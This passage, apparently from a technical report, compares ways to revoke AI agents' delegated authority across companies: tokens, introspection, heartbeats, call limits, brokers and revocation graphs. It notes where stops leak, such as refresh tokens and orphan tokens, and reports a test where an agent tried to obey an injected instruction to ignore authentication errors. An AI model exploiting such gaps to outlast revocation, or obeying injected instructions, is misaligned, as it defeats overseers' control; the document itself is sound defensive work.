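A's login service keeps the key K and gives A's agent the identifier "parts-dec-07" and the code s0. A's agent adds a restriction, computes s1 and passes s1 and the text, but not s0, to B's agent. B's agent adds a spending limit and passes s2 to C's agent in the same way. When C's agent presents the text and s2, A's order system recomputes the codes from K and checks that the last one matches s2. C's agent can add further restrictions, but it can't remove the spending limit because it doesn't have s1.

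A issued only the first of these tokens and has no record of the others, but it can easily stop the whole purchase at its own order system. Every later token includes the identifier "parts-dec-07", so the order system can reject them all by rejecting that identifier. Revocation therefore cascades without A needing any record of parent tokens. Stopping only C's agent is harder, because A can recognise that agent's token only if B's agent added a restriction that names C's agent.

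Macaroons work less well when other companies have to check them. A server needs K to check a macaroon, but anyone with K can also create new ones, so A would not want to share it. Designs such as Biscuit use public-key signatures instead, so B and C can check a token with A's public key. But they can do this without contacting A, so they may keep accepting the token after A has revoked it.

A can prepare for this by issuing a macaroon that works only with a recent statement from A's login service. If each statement lasts five minutes, C's agent has to keep fetching new ones, and A can stop providing them at noon. The server that checks the macaroon still doesn't need to contact A, but the agent does, so part of the advantage of working offline is lost.

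### A separate token for each MCP server

Suppose B runs an MCP server that searches for parts, and the server answers some searches by querying a stock service at C. A's agent has a token for B's server. MCP's authorization rules forbid the server to pass this token on, so the server needs a second token, issued for the stock service, to query C.

Kasselman and colleagues give similar advice for tools in general. They describe forwarding an agent's token as an anti-pattern because it makes the token easier to steal and helps an attacker move from one system to another. They say a tool should instead exchange the token for a new one, or use identity chaining if the next service has a different authorization server.

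If B's server forwarded the token to C, an overseer could cut off access at both services by revoking it. But both services would have to accept the same token, and either could misuse it at the other. With separate tokens, revoking the one for B's server stops A's agent from making new searches but doesn't affect the token that B's server uses at C. This may not matter if B's server contacts C only while answering a search. If the server has started a background job, such as checking stock every ten minutes, the job can continue until the second token expires or its issuer revokes it. Separate tokens also let C cut off B's server without disrupting the server's other work for A's agent.

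### Ten requirements for authority that crosses companies

*Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, an individual draft by Morgan Reece from August 2026, sets out what a complete solution would need. It is addressed to the IETF's working group on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) and deliberately proposes no mechanism. In the table, "the receiving company" is the company that must accept or refuse an agent's request.

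| | Requirement |
|---|---|
| R1 | Each hop passes on no more authority than it received, and the receiving company can verify this from what the agent presents |
| R2 | The receiving company can verify authority from another company without a prior agreement for that interaction |
| R3 | The receiving company can decide without calling the originating company at that moment |
| R4 | The agent proves that it controls the key tied to its authority |
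| R5 | Agents along the chain cannot secretly change the person for whom they act |
| R6 | An action needs to fall within both the agent's authority and that person's own entitlements |
| R7 | The receiving company can verify a revocation offline, and its revocation information has a maximum age |
| R8 | Each company keeps tamper-evident records that fit together into one account |
| R9 | The solution works with the identity and messaging systems that agents already use |
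| R10 | Certain actions require a human's approval of that exact action, which works only once |

According to Reece, no widely deployed mechanism lets a company verify such a chain locally and also supports revocation and a combined audit across companies. Identity chaining, for example, requires companies to already trust each other's keys, whereas R2 is meant for companies that may never have dealt with each other. Reece concedes that some initial act must still tie a key to a real company, but argues that the companies need to do this only once.

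In early reports on R10, the makers of two independent systems, EMILIA and OASNT, say they can tie a human's approval to one exact action. Neither system can yet carry the requirement for that approval along the delegation chain. If A required approval for every order above €1,000, that requirement might get lost between B and C. This matters less for orders in A's own system, where A can enforce the rule itself.

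All ten requirements assume that an agent has no other way to perform the action, so they don't cover C's agent using its own supplier accounts.

### Revoking without a call to the originating company

Reece acknowledges a tension between R3 and R7. Calling A before every action would slow agents down and stop their work whenever A's server was unavailable. It would also show A when and where its agents were using their authority. R3 therefore has the receiving company rely on information it has stored locally, which may not include a revocation made a minute ago.

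Suppose C accepts tasks from agents whose authority comes from A. A publishes a signed list of revoked delegations every five minutes, and C won't use a list more than ten minutes old. A publishes a list at 11:59, and the manager stops the purchase at 12:00. C should find the revocation in the next list, at 12:04. If C can't download that list, it may keep accepting the agent until 12:09, when the 11:59 list becomes too old to use. C must then refuse all agents from A, including the one ordering office chairs, until it gets a new list.

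The signature prevents anyone from passing off a false list as A's, and the age limit prevents an attacker from delaying the stop indefinitely by blocking the download. A could ask C to reduce the limit to one minute, but A would then have to publish a new list at least once a minute, and a short outage at A would halt all its agents' work at C. With an even shorter limit, C would in effect have to contact A before each action, which R3 is supposed to avoid.

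Reece suggests that the maximum age of the list should depend on the consequences of an action. C might accept an hour-old list for a price enquiry but require a one-minute-old list for an order. In either case, A depends on C to enforce the limit.

None of this is necessary when C's agent enters orders at A. A runs both the order system and the login service, so the order system can check whether a token is still valid without contacting another company. A can therefore avoid the compromise between R3 and R7 for the actions that commit its money directly.

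### A signed record of each hop

Several of Reece's requirements depend on knowing who delegated what to whom. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, propose a "delegation_chain" claim that adds a signed record to the token at each hop. For the step from B's agent to C's agent, the record might be:

```json
{
  "delegator_id": "spiffe://b.example/sourcing-agent",
  "delegatee_id": "spiffe://c.example/ordering-agent",
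  "delegation_timestamp": 1796644620,
  "scope": "orders:create",
  "root_evidence_ref": "parts-dec-07",
  "delegator_signature": "...",
  "as_signature": "..."
}
```

The two identifiers name the agents, and the timestamp is 11:57 on 7 December 2026. The authorization server must sign the record, and the draft recommends that the delegating agent sign it too. With both signatures, the server can't invent a delegation by itself, and the agent can't later deny having made one. The existing "act" claim lacks this protection because the authorization server writes it alone. Each record's scope must be the same as the previous record's or narrower.

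Liu and colleagues recommend including the claim in the assertion when authority passes between companies through identity chaining. The claim could fill the empty parent column in A's records. When C's agent asks A's login service for a token, the chain would show that B's agent had delegated the task, and the "root_evidence_ref" field would point to the manager's original approval. A could then revoke every token with that reference without affecting C's other work. But simpler implementations can omit the reference. This version of the draft also handles only linear chains, so it doesn't cover an agent that receives authority by two paths.

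The record also has no field showing whether a delegation is still in force, and the signatures remain valid after A has withdrawn the manager's approval, so B and C still have to learn about the revocation by other means.

### What the WIMSE group's agent document asks of each company

The July 2026 draft by Kasselman and colleagues, the basis for the WIMSE group's *draft-ietf-wimse-aims*, requires every agent to have a unique identifier and a credential cryptographically tied to it. The language model inside the agent must not have access to the credentials, because an attacker could plant instructions in a web page or document that cause the model to reveal them. To reach another company's systems, an agent should use identity chaining or a specification derived from it, such as Cross App Access.

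The text also lets any participant subscribe to notifications about revoked sessions, disabled users and similar events. A participant that receives a notification must enforce it without undue delay and stop using stored tokens and decisions that are no longer valid. But subscribing is optional, so C could follow the text in full without receiving any notifications from A, and would have no duty to act on a revocation it hadn't heard about. To prevent this, A would have to make subscribing a condition of its contract with B, and require B to pass the condition on to C.

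### The four routes compared

The table covers an agent that uses authority from A at another company's service. A can directly revoke access granted by tokens that its own login service issued for A's systems.

| Route | Who issues the last token | Who can revoke it | Whether A's revocation reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity chaining | The authorization server of the company that runs the service | That company | A can refuse new assertions, but existing ones and the tokens obtained with them work until they expire. Further hops can extend the wait. |
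| Cross App Access | The authorization server of the company that runs the service | That company | A's identity provider can refuse new assertions for every company that trusts it. Existing access tokens work until they expire, which takes 24 hours in the draft's examples. |
| Tokens the holder can narrow | The previous holder, without contacting A | The company that runs the service, by refusing the original identifier or the narrowed token | Only when that company receives A's revocation, or when the token needs a fresh statement that A refuses to give. |
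| MCP with a separate token for each service | The authorization server for the next service | The operator of that authorization server | No. Revoking the first token blocks new calls to the first server, but that server's own token for the next service still works. |

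## Choosing how long credentials last and how often they are checked

After Company A withdraws an agent's authority, the residual window lasts until the agent's token expires, the services it uses check with a server that has a record of the revocation, or the agent fails to get a renewal it needs. A can also notify the other companies of the revocation, but the notice may not arrive, so the window needs an upper limit that doesn't depend on the notice.

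### Short-lived tokens

A self-contained token is the simplest choice. Requests don't have to wait for the issuer, work continues while the issuer is offline, and the issuer doesn't see each call. *NEBULA* (2026), a specification for refresh tokens, describes self-contained tokens as appropriate where many services check tokens very often, but notes that their structure prevents immediate revocation. After access is revoked, a token that has already been issued works until it expires. In the worst case, A's login service issues a 15-minute token just before access is revoked at noon, and the token works until 12:15.

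A shorter credential lifetime reduces how long an agent can keep working after its access is revoked, but it makes agents depend more on the issuer. A thousand agents with 15-minute tokens need about one renewal a second in total. With one-minute tokens they need about 17 a second, and they all stop if the issuer's login service is down for more than a minute.

*AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents that use MCP and A2A, recommends tokens that last less than an hour over building a revocation system. Short-lived tokens may be enough for an agent that only looks up prices, but an agent that places 20 orders a minute can place 1,200 in an hour.

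### Adding up the lifetimes along a chain

Suppose B's authorization server issues 15-minute tokens, C's issues 60-minute tokens, and neither hears of A's revocation.

1. Just before 12:00, B's server accepts an assertion from A and issues a token that lasts until 12:15.
2. At 12:00, A revokes its agent's authority.
3. Just before 12:15, B's agent exchanges the token for one from C's server.
4. C's token works until 13:15.

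The window is 15 + 60 = 75 minutes, so at 20 calls a minute the agents can make 1,500 calls after the revocation. This ignores the short lifetime of the assertions that the companies exchange. With the 60-second assertions in the identity chaining draft, the total would be about 77 minutes.

If C's token may not outlast B's, it has to expire at 12:15 too. The window is then 15 minutes, or 300 calls, and adding more companies to the chain doesn't lengthen it. Kumar's profile includes this rule, as does *AIP*, in which a delegated token that extends its parent's expiry fails verification. But C's agent can't finish a 40-minute job with one token. It needs new authority at least every 15 minutes, and each renewal has to go back through B to A, which is inconvenient but gives A a regular opportunity to refuse.

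A refresh token can remove this limit. Suppose C's server issues a 24-hour refresh token with the access token just before 12:15. The agent can keep obtaining new access tokens from C until 12:15 the next day, and the last of them works until 13:15 that day. The window is now 25 hours and 15 minutes, enough for 30,300 calls. Some servers also replace the refresh token each time an agent uses it. If every replacement starts a new 24-hour period, the window has no upper limit. A refresh token from B has a similar effect, because B's agent can keep renewing its access at B and use it to obtain more tokens from C.

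B and C can revoke their own refresh tokens, but they have no reason to unless they hear from A. A therefore needs both companies to agree either not to issue refresh tokens for this work or to make them expire when the authority that A originally granted expires.

### Asking the issuer whether a token is still valid

*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015), also known as RFC 7662, defines a standard way for a service to ask about a token. A's order system sends the token to A's login service, which has to check everything that applies, such as whether the token has expired and whether anyone has revoked it. The reply can include the scope, the user and the expiry time, but only one field is compulsory. For a revoked token, the reply is:

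```json
{ "active": false }
```

This works for both self-contained tokens and reference numbers, so A can keep its existing tokens and add the check only at services where a late refusal would be harmful.

If the order system checks on every call whether the credential has been revoked, revocation blocks new calls immediately. When a credential is revoked at 12:00:00, the system will refuse a request at 12:00:01, though an order it accepted at 11:59:59 may still go through. Every call then needs a network round trip, and a thousand agents that each make 20 calls a minute would generate about 333 checks a second.

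The order system can reduce the load by caching replies, which means storing and reusing them for a while. If it caches them for 30 seconds, it needs at most about 33 checks a second for the same agents. But if it received a positive reply just before noon, it may accept the revoked token until almost 12:00:30, which allows ten more calls. Richer warns of this window and forbids caching a reply past the expiry time given in that reply. Highly sensitive services can turn caching off.

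The order system also needs a rule for when the login service doesn't respond. If it accepts tokens anyway, a revoked token can keep working during an outage until it expires, and an attacker may be able to cause the outage. If it refuses them, revoked agents stay blocked, but so do agents with valid tokens. For placing orders, refusing is usually better, since a delayed order tends to cost less than a wrong one.

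Introspection removes only part of the delay in revoking a token across companies. C's service would normally query C's authorization server about a token that C issued. If C's server hasn't received A's revocation, it will still report the token as active. The check removes the delay between C's server and C's service, but not the one between A and C.

One remedy is for the service to check every token in the chain, back to the first. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) considers a design that does this, with each token referring to its parent. Revoking any token then stops everything below it, but the delay grows with the length of the chain. If each check takes 50 milliseconds, a chain of three adds 150 milliseconds to every call. The service must also be able to reach all three companies, which conflicts with Reece's requirement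 that the service can decide without calling the originating company.

Within A, the login service can avoid this search by marking derived tokens as revoked when it revokes their parent. *ResidualAuth* (2026) points out that Vault, a widely used system for managing secrets, normally does this. Vault also supports "orphan" tokens, which have no parent and would keep working after the revocation.

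Introspection also reduces privacy. The issuer can see when and where an agent uses its token, and the service may learn the user's name from the reply. Richer suggests leaving out personal details or giving each service a different identifier for the same user, but the issuer can still see the pattern of calls.

### Credentials that lapse without a heartbeat

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes credentials that work only with a recent heartbeat, a short signed message that the delegating agent sends at regular intervals. To stop the agents below it, the delegating agent stops sending heartbeats. This helps most when the network is unreliable, because no revocation message has to reach the agents or the services they use.

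With the recommended settings, it works like this:

1. The parent numbers each ten-second interval and signs the current number with a key it uses only for heartbeats.
2. It sends the result, about 168 bytes, to its child agents.
3. When a child calls a service, the service sends it a random challenge.
4. The child signs the challenge together with its latest heartbeat, using its own key.
5. The service checks both signatures, confirms that the child's credential belongs to that parent, and refuses the call if the heartbeat is more than three intervals old.

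The service needs only a stored copy of the parent's public key and a reasonably accurate clock. If the parent stops just after sending the heartbeat for the interval that begins at 12:00:00, the service accepts that heartbeat during the same interval and the three after it, until 12:00:40. The general limit is the maximum age of a heartbeat, plus one interval, plus any error in the clocks:

*window ≤ 30 s + 10 s + clock error*

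In Deochake's test of these settings, the window was 39.2 seconds. In another test, with shorter intervals and three levels of agents, the service refused the lowest-level agent after 8.16 seconds. This was slightly over the stated limit of 8 seconds, but Deochake counts it as a pass.

Deochake also tested the design on five agents running GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. After the researcher killed their parent, the agents made 48 more tool calls in 11.9 seconds and then none. With one-hour OAuth tokens, they made 175 calls in 44.7 seconds, and the tokens still had almost an hour left. At the same rate, they could have made about 14,000 calls before the tokens expired, so comparing 48 with 175 understates the difference. In a separate test, an agent received an injected instruction to ignore authentication errors and carry on. It tried to, but the service rejected all ten of its calls.

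The paper's main claim, a 90-fold reduction in the window, is less informative because it compares a 40-second window with the one-hour window of a token that no service checks with the issuer. Compared with a five-minute credential, the reduction is 7.5-fold. Introspection without caching does better than heartbeats as long as the issuer is reachable. Deochake assumes that services accept tokens when introspection fails, but a service can refuse them instead.

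Missed heartbeats can also stop agents that nobody meant to stop. With the recommended settings, every agent below the parent halts after 40 seconds without receiving a heartbeat. In a simulation where the network lost 10% of heartbeats, services wrongly refused 0.15% of attempts. Reducing the maximum age from 30 seconds to 10 would halve the window but raise wrongful refusals to 1.11%. A parent can send several heartbeats in advance to cover a gap, but the agents may then be able to use them after the parent stops.

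The design depends on clocks instead of the network. If the service's clock runs 30 seconds slow, the window grows to 70 seconds, while a fast clock causes false refusals. A thief who obtains the parent's heartbeat key can keep producing valid heartbeats until the services replace their stored copy of the public key, which requires the network.

Stopping one child agent is harder than stopping all of them. Deochake's method is to stop sending heartbeats to that child, but all the children receive the same heartbeat, so a sibling could pass it on to the excluded child. In the purchase example, A would therefore do better to run separate parent agents for the parts and the office chairs.

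A would also need B and C to adopt the protocol beforehand, and C's service would have to check a signature for each level of the chain. Deochake ran the tests on a single workstation, some with simulated network delays, and did not test agents at different companies. The design is more private than introspection because A doesn't learn when C's service checks a heartbeat.

### Limiting the number of calls

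The faster an agent is, the more damage it can do before a revoked credential expires. South therefore suggested limiting credentials to a set number of operations, arguing that expiry times work poorly for fast agents. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) calculates how many calls an agent can make after revocation under each approach. With a timed token, it can still make up to its call rate multiplied by the token's lifetime. With a token that allows *n* calls, it can make at most *n*, because it must then return to the issuer, which refuses to renew the token.

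In Parakhin's simulation, an agent making 100 calls per unit of time made 6,000 calls after revocation when its token lasted 60 units, and 50 when its token allowed 50 calls. These results match the formulas exactly because the agent's speed was constant, so they confirm the arithmetic but don't show how real agents behave. The call limit had no advantage in a second scenario with ten slower agents, which made about 32 unauthorised calls on average with call limits and 30 with timed tokens. In a third scenario, the call limit reduced unauthorised calls 184-fold, more than in the first, but this result depended on a timed token that outlasted the whole simulation.

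An agent whose credential is limited to 50 calls must renew it after every 50, so 2% of calls require an extra request to the issuer. With a limit of ten, 10% do. At 20 calls a minute, an agent would use up 50 calls in two and a half minutes, and an outage at the issuer would then stop it. The issuer also learns roughly how fast each agent is working.

A signed token doesn't change when an agent uses it, so something other than the agent has to count the calls. *AGENTCAP* (2026), a proposed authorization system, puts the initial limit in the token and has a gateway track how many calls remain. If several services accept the same token, they need a shared counter, or an agent limited to 50 calls could make 50 at each service.

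The limit also applies to each token separately. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent authorised to buy one item, which delegates to two purchasing agents that may each buy one. Both stay within their limits, but together they buy two. *AGENTCAP* forbids a child token from having a higher limit than its parent, but that rule alone doesn't prevent the extra purchase. Zhou and Zhang propose reserving part of the shared limit before each purchase, so that no other agent can use it.

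Parakhin acknowledges that a compromised agent limited to *n* calls could choose the *n* most damaging ones. An order for €50,000 counts as one call, so A should combine the call limit with a spending limit. The token also needs an expiry time, because a slow agent could otherwise save its last few calls for next month. With both a call limit and an expiry time, the agent can make at most *n* calls, or its call rate multiplied by the token's lifetime if that is smaller.

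None of this helps if C's server renews the limit without hearing from A. C's agent could then get another 50 calls whenever it ran out, much as it could with a refresh token.

### A broker that keeps the real credential

A credential broker is a service that stores the credentials for other systems and uses them on an agent's behalf. *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026), an individual draft from July, describes one. The agent receives a delegation token that works only at the broker. For each call, it sends the broker this token and the requested operation. The broker checks the token, the agent's key and the permitted operations. It then makes the call with the real credential and returns only the result.

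If A ran such a broker in front of its order system, B's and C's agents could place orders without holding a credential that the order system accepts. They would get their delegation tokens from A's broker, which could revoke those tokens without waiting for B or C. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a similar design in which the secrets exist only at the broker, so a tool that bypasses the broker has no credential to present to the service.

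Under Sweeney's draft, a broker must invalidate a revoked token within one second and all the tokens derived from it within five. An agent making 20 calls a minute could make at most one or two more calls in that time. The draft sets these limits as requirements but reports no measurements. It also recommends that delegation tokens last 15 minutes and forbids more than an hour, so a derived token that the broker failed to revoke would still stop working within an hour of being issued.

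Tests of a different system in *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) offer some evidence that a broker can keep the window to seconds. The researchers cut the broker off from the service that reports revocations, and it refused every request once its five-second cache expired. This is the safe way to fail, but it also halts legitimate work.

The broker is a single point of failure, since no agent can work through it while it is down. It also makes every call travel two hops, may become a bottleneck, and has to understand the request format of every service behind it, according to *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026), a draft that expired in September. Hartman therefore recommends that, for most uses, the broker instead issue a short-lived token that the agent takes directly to the service. This is faster, but the agent again holds a token that may work until it expires.

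A broker is also an attractive target because it stores so many credentials. Hartman points to the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a gateway that holds companies' keys for many AI providers. Attackers put credential-stealing software into packages that LiteLLM's users installed. By Hartman's account, the campaign took more than 300 gigabytes of compressed credentials.

A broker also reduces privacy, sometimes more than introspection does, because it handles the content of each call, including any data the service returns. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes the same problem in services that route requests to language models and can read every prompt and response. A may not mind its own broker handling its orders, but B and C probably would mind if A's broker also handled their calls to suppliers.

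Sweeney's broker also keeps refresh tokens rather than giving them to agents. Another proposal would give agents delegated refresh tokens so that they could work while the user was offline. With a broker, an agent can work overnight without a refresh token, and A can still stop it within seconds.

### Choosing the settings for the purchase

The table compares the methods for a single service whose issuer or broker knows about the revocation. The number of calls is based on one agent making 20 a minute.

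| Method | Longest window for new calls | Calls after revocation | Added delay | If the issuer or broker fails | What the issuer or broker sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contained token, 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 300 | None per call | Agents work until their tokens expire | Renewals only |
| Introspection on every call | None | None | One query per call | The service must refuse all calls or risk accepting revoked tokens | Every use of a token |
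| Introspection, 30-second cache | 30 seconds | 10 | At most one query per token every 30 seconds | The same choice, once the cache expires | Roughly when each agent is active |
| Heartbeat every 10 seconds | 40 seconds, plus clock error | About 13 | A few signature checks | Agents stop within about 40 seconds | No individual calls |
| Limit of 50 calls | Until the agent has used them or the token expires | 50 | One renewal per 50 calls | Agents stop when their calls run out | How fast each agent works |
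| Broker, with Sweeney's targets | 1 second, or 5 for derived tokens | 1 or 2 | One extra hop per call | All agents behind it stop | The content of every call |

A can start by deciding how much damage it will accept. If the agents together make 20 calls a minute and A can tolerate 40 unwanted calls, the window for the whole chain must be two minutes or less. Fifteen-minute tokens would then last too long, even if no token outlasts its parent.

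A can use introspection without caching for orders in its own system, because it owns both the login service and the order system, and an extra fraction of a second matters little when placing an order. For reading the parts list, A can allow a 30-second cache, since a few reads after revocation probably do less harm.

A has less control over services at B and C. It can ask them to issue two-minute tokens, ensure that no token outlasts its parent, and not issue refresh tokens. If they agree only to 15-minute tokens with the same rules, A should plan for up to 300 calls after noon, or add a shared limit of 40 calls that only A can renew. If they won't rule out refresh tokens, A can't work out a maximum number of calls to plan for.

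## Choosing which agents to cut off and sending the revocation

At noon, Company A knows which purchase it wants to stop, but its login service must still identify which agents should lose authority and notify every server that accepts their tokens. The service can easily identify the wrong agents when several have delegated to the same helper, or when part of the delegation chain isn't in A's records.

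### Which agents should lose authority

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose an exact rule. They draw the delegations as a graph, with a node for each agent and an arrow (an "edge") from each agent that gives authority to the agent that receives it. The graph starts from one or more roots, the parties whose authority everyone accepts, such as the purchasing manager. An agent has authority if at least one path of valid delegations leads to it from a root. When somebody withdraws a delegation *e* from a graph *G*, the agents that should lose authority are:

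*reach(G) − reach(G without e)*

Here, *reach(G)* is the set of all nodes with a path from a root. The rule selects the agents that had authority before the withdrawal but not after it. These are the agents for which every path from a root used the withdrawn delegation. They can be found by searching the graph twice, once with *e* and once without. In the researchers' tests, this took about two milliseconds for 2,000 agents.

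A revocation system can cut off agents that should keep their authority (over-revocation), which disrupts legitimate work, or miss agents that should lose it (under-revocation), which leaves the stop incomplete.

For an example of over-revocation, suppose A runs a planning agent for each of its two factories. Both delegate to C's ordering agent, which delegates to C's delivery agent:

```
manager -> planner 1 -> ordering agent -> delivery agent
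manager -> planner 2 -> ordering agent
```

Planner 1 develops a fault, so A withdraws its delegation to the ordering agent. Many systems would use a tree cascade, which revokes the agent that held the withdrawn delegation and everything below it. This cuts off the ordering agent and the delivery agent, so factory 2 gets no parts either. Under the rule, neither agent should lose authority, because both still have a path through planner 2. The withdrawal doesn't change the set of five nodes.

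The ordering agent can still place orders, which an overseer may not want. If both delegations permit it to create any order, it could use planner 2's authority to finish planner 1's faulty purchase. A can prevent this by keeping a separate graph for each task or permission. In the graph for factory 1's parts, the only path runs through planner 1, so the ordering agent loses its authority to order those parts but keeps its authority for factory 2. A can build these graphs because VERA records the resource, the action and any constraints for each delegation.

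The rule also assumes that one valid path is enough to authorize an agent. If the ordering agent needed approval from both planners, losing either approval should stop it, and A would need a different formula. If the ordering agent is faulty, or somebody has stolen its key, A should withdraw every delegation to it, no matter who made it.

Under-revocation tends to happen at company boundaries. Suppose A's parts agent delegates to A's contracts agent, which delegates to C's ordering agent:

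```
manager -> parts agent (A) -> contracts agent (A) -> ordering agent (C)
```

If A withdraws the parts agent's delegation, both the contracts agent and the ordering agent should lose authority, because their authority came only through that delegation. A cascade limited to A's own agents revokes the contracts agent but not the ordering agent. Liu, Yu and Jiang point out that administrators normally revoke access one domain at a time.

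### Withdrawing two delegations at once

Now suppose both planners in the first graph used the wrong parts list, and A withdraws both their delegations at noon. If A's software calculates the effect of each withdrawal separately, each calculation treats the ordering agent as still authorised by the other planner. Neither calculation marks the ordering agent to be cut off, so it keeps working although nobody authorises it any more.

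A has to remove both delegations from the graph before it calculates which agents to cut off, so that the result includes the ordering agent and the delivery agent. A can also handle the withdrawals one at a time, as long as the software deletes the first delegation before it considers the second. The mistake is most likely when two servers process the two requests at the same time, using identical copies of the graph.

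To measure the effect, the researchers generated 200 random graphs of 80 agents and sampled almost 40,000 sets of two to four delegations to the same agent. Combining the separate results missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases. The average number missed was 0.24, and the maximum was five. The researchers built these graphs to contain many shared agents, so the 21% isn't an estimate of how often a real system would fail. But an overseer is most likely to withdraw several delegations together in an emergency, for instance when a compromised key signed them all.

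### How often agents share helpers

Liu, Yu and Jiang also looked for these patterns in LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agent workflows. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each and recorded which agent called which in 500 traces. In 13 of the 25 combinations, at least one agent received authority from two or more others. In eight, agents run by different deployers (organisations or administrative domains) shared a helper.

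The researchers then replayed 1,960 withdrawals, each of a single delegation, and compared the agents each method would revoke with those that should be revoked under the rule.

| Method | Withdrawals it got exactly right | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| Tree cascade | 35.7% | It cut off the shared agent in all 320 selected cases where that agent had another valid delegation |
| Cascade confined to one deployer | 49.0% | It missed agents in all 880 cases where the right answer included another deployer's agents |

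The 500 traces come from 25 combinations, each run 20 times. Repeating a combination mainly checks that the software does the same thing each time, so for questions about the shape of the graphs, the sample is 25. The researchers also designed the workloads themselves, so 13 out of 25 isn't an estimate of how common shared agents are in companies' workflows.

As a partial check, the researchers extracted 47 graphs from the published code of 28 LangGraph applications by other developers, and 31 of the graphs had a node with more than one parent. Most of the 47 contained loops, which the rule can't handle directly. In the 18 without loops, a tree cascade gave the wrong answer for 54.9% of delegations. The graphs came from reading the code, so they may differ from what the applications do when they run.

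A replay also can't show whether a revocation would work. The researchers used the complete record of each workflow to calculate who should lose authority, but no company had to receive a message or refuse a request. They deliberately leave delivery of the revocation to other systems.

A would first have to get the graph. In VERA, the parent's company signs each delegation, and the recipient's company signs a list of all the delegations its agent has accepted. The companies must also jointly sign a list of every agent that has authority. With these records, C could check A's list of revoked agents without contacting A, and A couldn't make a shared agent look cut off by leaving out one of its other delegations. A company that signed contradictory records could still defeat the check. The evidence for one revocation was about two-thirds the size of the full graph, so B might have to show A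 which other customers its agents work for.

### Asking a server to revoke one token

Once A has its list, it has to tell the servers. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines the basic OAuth method. A client sends a token and its own credentials to a revocation address at the authorization server that issued the token. The server refuses the request if it didn't issue the token to that client.

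This rule stops one client from revoking another's tokens, but it also stops the overseer, A, from asking C's server to revoke the token that B's agent uses there, because A isn't that token's client. A can ask B's server to revoke the token that A's agent uses at B. The request has to contain the token, and A's agent may have the only copy, so A should send the request before shutting that agent down. Once the token is revoked, A's agent can't use it to give B's agent new work, but the revocation doesn't cancel the task B's agent already has.

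A doesn't need this procedure for tokens its own login service issued. Lodderstedt and colleagues note that a server may invalidate tokens at any time in response to a security threat, and users may withdraw their grants.

A should send the refresh token if there is one, because a server that can revoke access tokens should then also invalidate every access token based on the same grant. If the client sends an access token instead, the server can choose whether to revoke the matching refresh token. Servers must support revoking refresh tokens, but support for revoking access tokens is only recommended.

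The standard says invalidation is immediate but warns that, in practice, "some servers know about the invalidation while others do not". It tells implementers to minimise this delay but sets no maximum. For self-contained tokens, it says the authorization server could notify the resource server directly, but in 2013 no standard defined how.

The server answers a revocation request with the HTTP code 200 whether it revoked the token or the token was invalid to begin with. A request with a miscopied token therefore gets the same answer as a successful one, while the real token keeps working. If the server returns 503, the client must assume that the token still exists and may try again later.

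### Asking a server to revoke everything a user has

Parecki's Global Token Revocation proposal lets security tools, as well as identity providers, ask for all of a user's tokens to be revoked at once. The caller doesn't need to have the tokens or know how many exist. It sends the authorization server an identifier for the user, such as an email address, and proves its own identity, preferably with a signed statement that expires after about five minutes.

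The server must then revoke all of the user's refresh tokens and make the user log in again before it issues new ones. It should also invalidate access tokens, but Parecki accepts that this may be technically impossible for self-contained tokens. B could therefore comply fully with such a request from A's identity provider while an existing access token kept working until it expired.

B's server answers with HTTP code 204, which means that it has accepted the request and begun revoking. The draft adds an optional second message that the server can send to tell callers it has finished, once it has revoked all the user's tokens and is enforcing the new login. This message covers only the work of B's authorization server. It doesn't cover tokens that C issued to B's agent, or work that B's agent has already accepted.

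The method also suits people better than agents. A could avoid disrupting the manager's other applications by naming the agent's own user account, if it has one, but an agent with a working key might complete the required login within a second. A dismissed employee can't log in again once the company has disabled the account. A or B would likewise have to disable the agent's account or key.

The Parecki draft has also expired. It was last revised in February 2026, and the IETF archived it in late August, though a new revision could revive it.

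### Subscribing to revocation events

The Shared Signals Framework instead has companies arrange beforehand to notify each other. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved it as a final specification in September 2025, along with the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), which defines particular kinds of notice.

In Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues (2025), in *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0*, the company that sends notices is the transmitter and the company that gets them is the receiver. The notices travel over a stream, a standing arrangement between the two. For A to notify B:

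1. B asks A's server to create a stream. B lists the kinds of event it wants and chooses how to receive them.
2. A replies with the kinds of event it will send, which may be fewer.
3. B may have to add the people or agents it wants to hear about. A's server can include everyone by default or no one.
4. When something happens, A puts a signed event on the stream.
5. B receives the event and decides what to do about it.

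The receiver has to start the subscription process, so A can't enrol B or C in the middle of an emergency. If nobody has subscribed, no one receives the event. The OpenID Foundation issue *Make event queueing explicit* (2025) describes placing the event on "zero or more streams".

B can choose between two delivery methods. With push delivery, A sends each event to an address at B straight away. *Push-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP* (Backman, Jones and colleagues) has the receiver report in its reply whether the transmission succeeded. According to an IETF draft of the same standard, A can discard the event once B reports success, so A won't send it again if B then loses it. With poll delivery, B asks A for new events. This is the default if B doesn't choose, and it suits a receiver that can make outgoing connections but doesn't want to accept incoming ones. However,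 if B asks every five minutes, it may learn of the stop five minutes late.

A stream can fail without anyone noticing. A may pause or disable it. A should keep events for later while the stream is paused, though it may drop some, and keeps none while it is disabled. A may also set an inactivity limit and pause, disable or delete the stream if B is inactive for too long. For a push stream, only B's requests to manage the stream count as activity, so B could lose its subscription after months of receiving every event if it made no such requests. A must tell B before pausing or disabling the stream.

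Stops should be rare, and a silent stream looks the same as a broken one, so either side can arrange a verification event, which is a harmless test message. B's acknowledgement shows that delivery works from end to end, including the check of A's signature. B also can't ask A for the current state. The notes of *WG meeting 20260203* (2026) record this limitation and a proposal to add such a query, with a device's security status as the example.

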